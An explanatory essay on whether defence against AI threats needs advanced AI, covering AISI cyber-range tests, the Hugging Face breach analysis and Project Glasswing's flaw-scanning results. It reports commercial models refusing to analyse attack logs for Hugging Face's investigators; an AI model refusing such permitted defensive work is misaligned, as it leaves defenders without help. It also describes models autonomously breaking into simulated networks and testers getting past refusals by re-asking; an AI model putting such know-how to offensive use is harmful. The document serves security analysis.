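# Using Advanced AI to Defend Against AI Threats, and the Safeguards That Work Needs

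## What countermeasures against AI threats are

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI system that searches program code for security flaws, had helped its analysts find a critical flaw in the database software SQLite. Attackers already knew of the flaw and were about to use it, but Google reported it for repair before they did. Ten months later the company described criminals using AI for the opposite purpose, to build a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about.

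An *AI threat* is serious harm that AI makes possible or much easier. It can happen because people misuse a system or because a system acts against its operators' intentions. A *countermeasure* is a tool, method or institution that prevents, detects, blocks or repairs that harm after the dangerous capability exists. People who build countermeasures therefore assume that somebody already has the capability or soon will.

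Google is the only source for both episodes, and both accounts need qualifying. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Sandra Joyce (2025), the company's vice president for threat intelligence, believed that no AI agent had directly foiled a real attack of this kind before, but she credited Big Sleep together with human intelligence work on what the attackers were planning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the criminals' exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to bypass the second login step in a popular administration tool and attack many users at once, but their own mistakes probably got in the way. Google claims only that its discovery of the plan "may have prevented" the attack. The software's maker has since issued a fix.

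### Flaws, frontier models and open weights

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another person's files or logging in without a password. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the correction. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" when the software's developers do not yet know about it, so no patch exists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to break into, for 27 years.

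Finding flaws is a *dual-use capability*, meaning it serves both attack and defence. Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a flaw. Attackers then write an exploit, while defenders write a patch and may also write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. Biology has the same problem, which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, described to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. An AI that has learned from molecular biology data can help design medicines, but it can also help a bad actor design a biological or chemical weapon (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

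The capabilities that cause most concern tend to appear first in *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general language model that performs well across the board and is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Because such capabilities can appear in a general-purpose model, a developer cannot avoid the problem simply by declining to build cyber weapons.

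A model also does not stay at the frontier for long. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another firm claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Many smaller groups can therefore afford capabilities that only a few laboratories had a few years earlier.

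*Open-weight models* spread capabilities faster still. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access through a connection the company can monitor and cut off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and permanently loses that control. Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team with the weights can often remove a model's protections cheaply. They also see benefits in openness, including innovation, outside scrutiny and less concentration of power in a few firms. Keeping weights secret is not a reliable alternative. Meta at first gave the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who asked, and someone leaked them online within a week.

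### How countermeasures differ from regulation, alignment and misuse safeguards

Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful way to separate these. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider effects. In their example, a criminal has a model write personalised fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state. Society can intervene before any link. Measures aimed at development and diffusion change which capabilities exist and who has them. They call measures aimed at the later links adaptation, which they divide into avoiding the harmful use (making staff contact details harder to find), defending against it (training staff to spot the emails) and remedying the damage (having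 planted misleading documents among the real ones). Broadly, countermeasures act on this later part of the chain.

In this debate, *regulation* means rules that try to stop a dangerous system from existing or spreading. Bengio's testimony includes several, such as licences for developers of highly capable systems and independent audits. Countermeasures are for cases where such rules fail, arrive late or do not bind the people they need to. A law can also be a countermeasure. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, count a law against election interference as adaptation, because it governs what people do with AI rather than the AI itself.

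*Alignment* is the work of making a system behave as its developers and operators intend. Bengio compares the difficulty to that of writing a contract. No company can write down everything it expects of a supplier, so a supplier can keep to the letter of the agreement while defeating its purpose. An AI system can do the same with the goal its designers specify. Solving this would remove one source of AI threats but not the other, misuse, because a perfectly aligned model would still commit fraud for an operator who intended it to. Alignment also matters to countermeasures because a misaligned defensive AI is itself a threat.

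Countermeasures are hardest to distinguish from *misuse safeguards*, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or block the answers. Google, for instance, uses automatic classifiers on its Gemini models, trains protections into them and shuts down abusers' accounts. Such safeguards also operate after the dangerous capability exists, so they would count as countermeasures under a loose definition. They differ in that they limit only what one company's model will do. A practical test is whether the measure still helps after the attacker switches to a different model, as a patch for a software flaw does and a refusal from Gemini does not.

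### Some hard cases

A spam filter is a countermeasure against AI threats when it blocks harmful messages that attackers used AI to produce, whether or not the filter itself uses AI. Filtering ordinary junk mail, a nuisance that long predates AI, does not count. Joyce reports that attackers now use AI to remove the telltale signs of fraudulent email, getting the slang right and fitting each message to its recipient. A filter that stops such a message from reaching someone with access to a power station's controls is blocking an AI threat. Google has added a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam to Gmail's defences, and says that Gmail now blocks 20 per cent more spam than before. That figure is the company's own and covers all spam, so it is weak evidence of how well Gmail blocks the most harmful messages.

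A vaccine designed with AI is ordinary medicine when it protects against seasonal influenza, and a countermeasure against AI threats when it protects against a pathogen that someone engineered with a model's help. A vaccine designed without AI would also be a countermeasure in the second case. Many biological defences will serve both purposes, which is an argument for funding them, because they will still be useful if the attack never comes.

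*A model that watches another model* is harder to classify. Suppose a company uses one AI system to read everything a second system does and flag anything suspicious. If the watcher is meant to catch customers who ask for help with a weapon, it is a misuse safeguard, and those customers can go elsewhere. If it is meant to catch sabotage by the second system itself, it is a countermeasure. It isn't alignment work, because it is there in case alignment may have failed. It covers the threat completely while the second system stays on the company's computers, but stops working if that system copies itself elsewhere.

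Whether *a retaliatory cyberattack* is a countermeasure depends on whether it blocks or repairs harm. A government blocks harm if it breaks into a gang's servers during an attack and switches them off, but doing the same a month later as punishment neither blocks nor repairs any harm from that attack. Punishment might still deter the next gang, and Bernardi and colleagues include credible threats of punishment among their ways of avoiding harmful use. That seems right for a standing policy that criminals know about and believe. The argument is much less convincing for a single act of revenge, and weaker still when the attacker is an AI system outside anyone's control, since nobody knows whether such a system would respond to threats. Unlike a patch, retaliation also risks hitting the wrong party.

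The definition leaves out some real harms. People who lose their jobs to AI may need help, and Bernardi and colleagues mention compensation for them as an example of adaptation. But job loss of this kind doesn't involve anyone misusing a system or a system disobeying its operators, so it is not an AI threat as defined above.

### Dangerous-capability work

Developing countermeasures sometimes involves *dangerous-capability work*, which is research, testing or defensive work in which people make an AI system do, or allow it to do, things that would cause serious harm outside the test setting. For example, Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview look for flaws in real software and develop many working exploits, nearly all of it without human steering. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted one result from their account, a web browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities.

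Defenders have sound reasons to build working exploits. An exploit settles whether a flaw is serious and shows early what attackers will be able to do once they have models as good. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. It therefore gave the model to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their most important systems. But while the work continues, somebody's computers hold a collection of usable attacks on the world's browsers and operating systems, along with a model that can make more.

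### Where the idea comes from

The idea that defence should get ahead of attack predates today's AI. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* proposed "differential technological development", which means influencing the order of invention by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the dangers posed by others. Bostrom favoured this approach because he doubted that bans on commercially valuable technologies could ever be completely effective. In biology, his examples of protective technologies were vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors.

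Bostrom wrote that developments that help offence and defence equally are "neutral from a security perspective", unless a responsible country makes them and so gains a lead over its potential enemies. An AI that finds software flaws looks very much like one of these developments. Under his scheme, speeding it up is no gain in itself, and any security benefit depends on who has it first and how they use the lead time.

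Bengio gave the idea its present form. His Senate testimony made three recommendations: regulation, research on AI safety, and research on countermeasures against "rogue AIs". That September, his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), in the *Journal of Democracy*, set out the third at length. It argued that regulation would probably not be foolproof and the stakes were extreme, so humanity needed "a Plan B". He meant this to add to the other two recommendations and asked governments to commit to all three at once. In written comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio asked for open research on safety but classified research on countermeasures. The essay explains that publishing the defences would help an attacker design around them. Under his proposal, a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do the countermeasures research.

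Bengio uses "rogue AI" more broadly than most writers, who mean a system that pursues harmful goals outside human control. He includes any powerful AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, even when a human operator wants it to. He would therefore count a model running a cyberattack on a terrorist's orders as a rogue AI, while most others would call this misuse.

Two similar proposals followed within a year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay called "My techno-optimism" in late November 2023, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's position is called "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, though he also uses the "d" for decentralisation and democracy. Like Bengio, he worries about concentrated power.

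Societal adaptation, proposed by Bernardi and colleagues in 2024, is the broadest of these ideas. They compare it to climate adaptation, which people pursue alongside emissions cuts because some warming will happen anyway. Their measures, many of which need no AI, include AI-enhanced cyber defence, spare capacity in the power grid and, in an extreme case, rerunning an election.

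## Why defence will probably need advanced AI

Since many adaptation measures need no AI, showing that defenders should use it takes a further argument, and showing that they need the most capable models takes more still. Bengio put the core of it in one sentence in 2023: people who face an opponent cleverer than themselves would do well to get help that "also surpasses human intelligence". Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

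1. Rules will not stop every dangerous system or every dangerous user.
2. Attacks run by AI will exceed what defenders can handle at the pace of human labour, in speed, number or novelty.
3. Comparable AI in defenders' hands narrows the gap.
4. Defences that use no AI will not be enough.

Nearly all the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers can stage attacks on simulated networks and count how often the attacks succeed. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment with an engineered pathogen, so for biology the argument relies much more on analogy.

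### Rules will not stop everyone

Bengio gives several reasons why even good regulation will have gaps. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Companies and armies that compete with each other may skimp on safety. Terrorists and organised criminals will ignore the rules on purpose, and other people will break them through negligence. The rules may also arrive late or fail to achieve their purpose, because nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate the risks.

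Bengio adds in a later essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that laws, regulators and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up. He also doubts that the usual way of fixing laws would work, in which governments repeatedly close the loopholes that companies' lawyers find. An AI system smarter than the best legal team would find loopholes too, and governments might not get many chances to close them.

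Events since then mostly support him, and open-weight models are the clearest case. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, measured how far these models trail the best closed ones at computer attacks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before it, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. So a rule that binds only today's leading companies may hold back a given capability for roughly half a year.

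International agreement moves more slowly than that. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that in 2027 people will also be able to download open models about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026.

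This premise is hard to deny because it claims only that some dangerous systems and users will get through. For the same reason, it isn't an argument against regulation. Rules that stop most dangerous users leave fewer attacks to defend against, and rules that widen the gap between closed and open models give defenders more time to prepare.

### AI attacks and human-paced defence

The second premise was a thought experiment when Bengio wrote. He imagined armies of AI "trolls", each studying its target's online presence before trying to change that person's politics, and millions of computer viruses working together in ways no human team could devise. AISI has since tested a narrower threat by checking whether a model can attack a company's network from beginning to end without human help. It runs these tests on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

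One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes two later models,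 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, as nearly completing the full 32-step simulation.

These were easy targets in some important ways. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

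A harder range, Zero Energy, partly answers that question. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. The network had single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watched each machine for malicious activity. Its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the range took five months to design,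 build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' misuse safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' stronger protections for login secrets was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to work to reach. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their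 own.

Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, found a clearer limit. It reported that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, though Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52 per cent on tests of evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. If models' ability to evade detection has stalled while their other capabilities improve, an attentive security team still has a good chance of catching an AI attacker.

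**Speed.** AISI also estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, under a tight limit on how much text the model could process. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, which means nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The longest horizons are uncertain because the test includes only six tasks of eight hours or more.

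A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, though, and is a poor guide to how quickly an attack unfolds. On Zero Energy, the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. An alert team would have had most of a day to notice the faster model, so speed alone would not defeat human defenders if they faced one such attack at a time.

Defenders are unlikely to face AI attacks one at a time. Help Net Security puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Open-weight models are weaker but cheaper still to run. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at one of its ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, against $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. By comparison, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in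 the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 of them, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

Real attacks also appear to be increasing. ITPro reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of that rise may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November, but the government has not publicly named the tools.

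**Novelty** is the least supported part of the premise. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the recent attacks exploited old weaknesses and involved no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The changes were in speed, persistence and low cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

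Zero Energy is some evidence the other way. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A model can reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's risk framework by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and in September it classified Astra as Critical. But a model also counts as Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, so the classification alone doesn't establish that Astra invents new strategies.

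The number of attackers is therefore the strongest reason to think defence will probably need advanced AI. A competent human team can probably handle one AI attacker, but probably not several hundred that are cheap to run and run continuously. Human labour would then be a bottleneck even if none of the attacks were new.

### Whether AI helps defenders: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's open AI models. Hugging Face's security team used AI to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days.

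Commercial models refused to work on the material, possibly because the log of an attack is full of attack commands, and a safeguard that looks for such commands cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The team instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from AISI's comparison, on computers it controlled. As AISI notes, self-hosting also means that no data goes back to the model's provider. This is useful because the logs of a break-in may well contain passwords and customers' details.

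The case is good evidence that defenders needed AI. Days matter after a break-in, because defenders can't be confident they have shut the intruder out until they know which machines and passwords it reached. The time saved is presumably an estimate, since there was little reason to repeat the whole job by hand, but a large saving is believable for work like sorting thousands of log entries into a timeline.

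The breach is much weaker evidence that Hugging Face needed the *most capable* AI. GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, less than halfway through. It was still good enough to reconstruct the real attack. The breach doesn't show whether a frontier model would have done better, because the commercial models refused. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and a stronger model with the same refusals would not have helped.

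The case is also limited because reconstructing an attack happens after the attacker is in, and the third premise requires AI to help earlier as well. Defenders have some advantages at that earlier stage, since they own the network, have its documentation, and can search it for weaknesses before anybody attacks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own research platform. A direct test would set an AI attacker against an AI defender on a range like Zero Energy, which had no such defender. Until somebody publishes such a test, "narrows the gap" is a reasonable expectation supported by one good example.

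### Defences that need no AI

Many defences work just as well against a machine as against a person. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough. Network segmentation divides a company's systems into compartments, so an intruder in one cannot move freely into the next. Memory-safe programming languages rule out a class of errors in which a program reads or overwrites memory it should leave alone. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. A physical barrier can be as simple as a valve that only a person standing beside it can turn.

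Formal verification and physical barriers are especially clear examples of defences that don't require the defender to be as smart as the attacker. If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, a cleverer attacker gains no advantage, and no model can reach a system through a cable that doesn't exist.

British officials lean towards this side of the argument. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the tools to protect the country from AI attacks "already exist" and acknowledges that none of his advice is new. It includes taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, using passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords), keeping tested backups and retiring systems that nobody can patch or monitor. According to ITPro, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar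 routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and weaknesses in remote-access services. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections, which NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls "tech on the cheap".

One argument that defenders would still need AI is that if organisations closed the easy routes, capable attackers would look for others, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The 88 per cent figure only describes how attackers got in while those routes were open.

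Zero Energy also shows how fragile good defences can be in practice. Specialists spent five months on that network, which had separate compartments and strong login controls, but one wrong router setting let the models spoof their way past part of the protection. A small business with one part-time technician will make more mistakes. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, because a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and somebody has to write the specification and keep the real system consistent with it.

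The better reply is that defenders have little time. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and he expects open models with Astra's abilities during 2027. People take a long time to rewrite old software in a memory-safe language, prove important programs correct and find every forgotten machine with an internet connection. AI may be the only way to do this work widely enough before the attackers' models improve. This use of a dangerous tool is attractive because the model needn't stay connected to the system it helped to secure. A patched program or a properly divided network keeps protecting the system after the model is switched off.

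AI won't remove every obstacle, however. One security executive told ITPro he was frustrated that default passwords are still being discussed after more than 20 years. Changing one takes a minute and doesn't require AI. Energy companies run old equipment that wasn't designed to connect to the internet, and replacing it takes money and the board's support. Where neglect is the cause, a better model will mostly find more problems that nobody fixes.

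The fourth premise is therefore wrong as a general claim about what can stop an AI attacker. It still holds for timing, because organisations will probably need AI's help to put AI-free defences in place widely and soon enough.

### The objection that this licenses a race

If each side needs AI at least as good as its opponent's, each has a reason to build something better. The same capabilities serve both attack and defence, so every improvement also makes the threat worse, and the defender then needs to improve its AI again.

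Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) is one example of this reasoning. It begins with evidence that a frontier model can carry out a complete attack on a real network, and concludes that the United States must create and sustain "cyber overmatch". Its subtitle calls for accelerating AI for offence as well as defence. Booz Allen is a consultancy that does a great deal of work for the US government, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The same evidence would support better defence just as well, and the step to more offence needs its own argument.

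In 2023, Bengio wanted to ban his proposed defence laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance, because that would stimulate an arms race. But he also wanted defensive AIs to surpass rogue ones, which he expected people to build from the latest published research. His laboratories would therefore have to advance the technology beyond what anyone had published, and do so in secret. A rival government that can't see inside a laboratory can't know that its work is purely defensive, and may well assume that it isn't. Bengio proposed that many countries oversee the laboratories together. That might reassure those countries, but it is less clear why it would reassure a government outside the group.

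The objection is stronger because capabilities spread quickly. If open models follow the frontier by 4 to 7 months, a company that builds a more capable model for defenders may also bring forward the date when attackers get one as good. To the extent that followers copy the leaders, each advance made for defence helps create the threat it is meant to counter. If the followers would get there just as soon on their own, holding back only deprives defenders of their lead. Nobody has measured how far each is true, and people who work at the frontier have an obvious reason to believe that their rivals would manage without them.

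Still, the objection does not apply to every use of AI in defence. Hugging Face did not advance the frontier when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own logs, and neither does a hospital that uses an existing model to check its network settings. The four premises justify using existing AI, but they justify building stronger AI only if we also assume that defenders must match or beat whatever attackers may have next.

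### Slowing development instead

The main alternative is to slow down frontier AI development. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 represents this approach. An open letter of March 2023, signed by Bengio among many others, had already called for a temporary halt to more powerful systems. Bengio accepts that slowing down has drawbacks, such as finding a cure for cancer a little later, but thinks it is worth it for the time to learn how to control the technology. He also argues that if countries could coordinate perfectly, nobody would strictly need to solve alignment, because everyone could refrain from dangerous experiments.

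Slowing AI development fits well with much of what defenders need. Organisations could do most of what the NCSC advises with today's tools if they had more time. If AI capabilities stopped advancing for a year, hospitals and power companies could catch up instead of facing a more capable attacker every few months. Existing models could still help them, so on this view a slowdown and AI-based defence are complementary.

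They conflict when only some developers slow down. Suppose the leading companies paused for six months while open-weight developers continued at their present pace. A gap of 4 to 7 months would shrink to almost nothing, and defenders would lose most of the period in which they have better models than attackers do. This assumes that the followers can keep up their pace with nobody ahead to learn from, which may well be false. Even so, whether a slowdown helps defenders depends a good deal on who takes part.

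A slowdown also can't undo the release of GLM-5.2, because nobody can recall it from the people who have downloaded it. The first premise applies to agreements to slow down too, since some developers will not sign and some who sign may cheat. A country would need defences against the models already in circulation whether it backed a slowdown or a race.

### Some AI, frontier AI or AI smarter than the attacker

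The claim that defence will need *some* AI is well supported. Rules will let some attackers through, those attackers can run thousands of attempts at low cost, and people can't read logs or repair systems fast enough to keep up. Hugging Face is a real example of a defender in that position. AI need not be the main defence, though, and in many organisations passkeys will do more good than an AI model.

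Defenders need frontier AI for some jobs, such as finding weaknesses before an attacker does. The best evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the Zero Energy network, while OpenAI's next generation of models got in on every completed run. If the network's owners had used Sol to look for ways in, they would have seen every attempt fail and might have wrongly concluded that they were safe. A model several months behind the frontier may well be enough for reconstructing an attack, checking settings or deploying known protections, provided that it doesn't refuse the work.

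The claim that defenders need AI *smarter than the attacker* has the least support. Bengio's sentence about an enemy smarter than humans is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that the defender's system must be smarter than the attacker's. A defender can disconnect a machine, check a proof or restore a backup without outthinking anybody. This version of the claim also encourages a race more than the others do, because both sides can't be ahead at once. Acting on it would also mean relying on a system that people may be unable to control. The claim might still be right about an attacker far beyond human ability that can get past every barrier people know how to build. Nobody has shown that such an attacker exists, and the tests so far, in which the models faced no active defenders, can't show how close one is.

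## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Finding weaknesses before an attacker does is the defensive job that most clearly calls for a frontier model, and by late 2026 there were enough results to judge how well it works. The important question is whether a new capability makes successful attacks rarer or more common once both sides can use it (the *balance between attack and defence*). For a tool that finds software flaws, this depends on who finds flaws faster, who acts on them faster and who is harmed by mistakes.

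A company searching its own product for flaws has the source code and may, for the moment, have a better model than the attacker, so it should often find them first. Fixing a flaw is harder than exploiting it, because the company needs a correction running on every customer's machine, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. A faulty update can also bring customers' work to a halt, whereas an attacker whose exploit fails can try again. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in 2024 disrupted airports around the world. Developers and system administrators therefore test patches first, which takes time.

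### From scan to installed patch

Repairing a software flaw takes eight steps: scanning the code, reproducing the flaw, rating its severity, disclosing it to the software's maintainers, writing a patch, testing it, distributing it and installing it. AI has helped most with scanning.

To start a scan, the operator gives the model a program and a short instruction. The model looks for places where the program might fail, tests each one and writes up what it finds, often with a working exploit. Someone else then tries to reproduce each reported flaw, because models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. A flaw is easy to confirm when it makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't, since the program crashes or an automatic checker detects the error. A missing permission check is harder to confirm, because the program runs normally and only someone who knows how it should behave can tell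 something is wrong.

The severity rating determines which flaws get fixed first. The finder then tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have had time to fix the flaw, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. By convention, the finder waits 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, until about 45 days after the patch.

Models can also write patches. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI systems found and patched zero-days in real software during the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Developers still need to test that a patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else. They then release it, often on a fixed schedule such as Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday. Each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch.

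### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing is the largest published trial of this process. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, most of them makers of widely used software, and also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that the open-source scan had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked only some of those by then:

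| High or critical flaws in open-source software | Number | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Candidates assessed so far | 1,752 | Six independent security firms; Anthropic in a few cases |
| Of those assessed, real flaws | 1,587 | The same assessors |
| Of those assessed, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same assessors |
| Disclosed to maintainers | about 530 | Anthropic's estimate, partly from its model's own ratings |
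| Patched | 75 | Anthropic, from public advisories and its own search for patches |

The model raised few false alarms, since about 91 per cent of the assessed cases were real flaws. It was less reliable on severity, and the assessors confirmed only 62 per cent of the assessed cases as high or critical. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unassessed candidates resemble the assessed ones, so the true number is lower if the assessors began with the most convincing reports.

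Some of the 530 disclosed flaws are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for an assessment. Anthropic sent 1,129 such reports, including 175 that only the model had rated high or critical. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for disclosure.

The partners' results are larger but harder to check, because the partners supplied the counts and no outside firm assessed them as a whole. Anthropic says that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version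 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Some of the increase may come from a bigger effort by Mozilla as well as a better model. Mozilla's figure is more useful than Cloudflare's because it counts flaws that were fixed.

### Why so few patches at first

The 75 patches cover about 14 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed and little more than 1 per cent of the candidates. The security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

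Anthropic gives three reasons for the low count. First, most of the disclosures were still inside the 90-day window, so more patches should follow. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches. Third, maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had more reports than they could handle, including a flood of poor ones that other people had generated with AI. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down so they would have time to design patches.

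The first two reasons would make the problem look worse than it is, but the third is a real limit on what the project can achieve. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only completed repairs, so it would leave out the slowest ones.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy is partly right. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But it could publish how many flaws each partner finds and fixes each month without revealing where they are.

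Companies that own the code can fix flaws much faster, because they do not have to find a volunteer, persuade that person that the flaw is real and wait until that person has time to fix it. Anthropic also sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a customer's programs and proposes fixes. In three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

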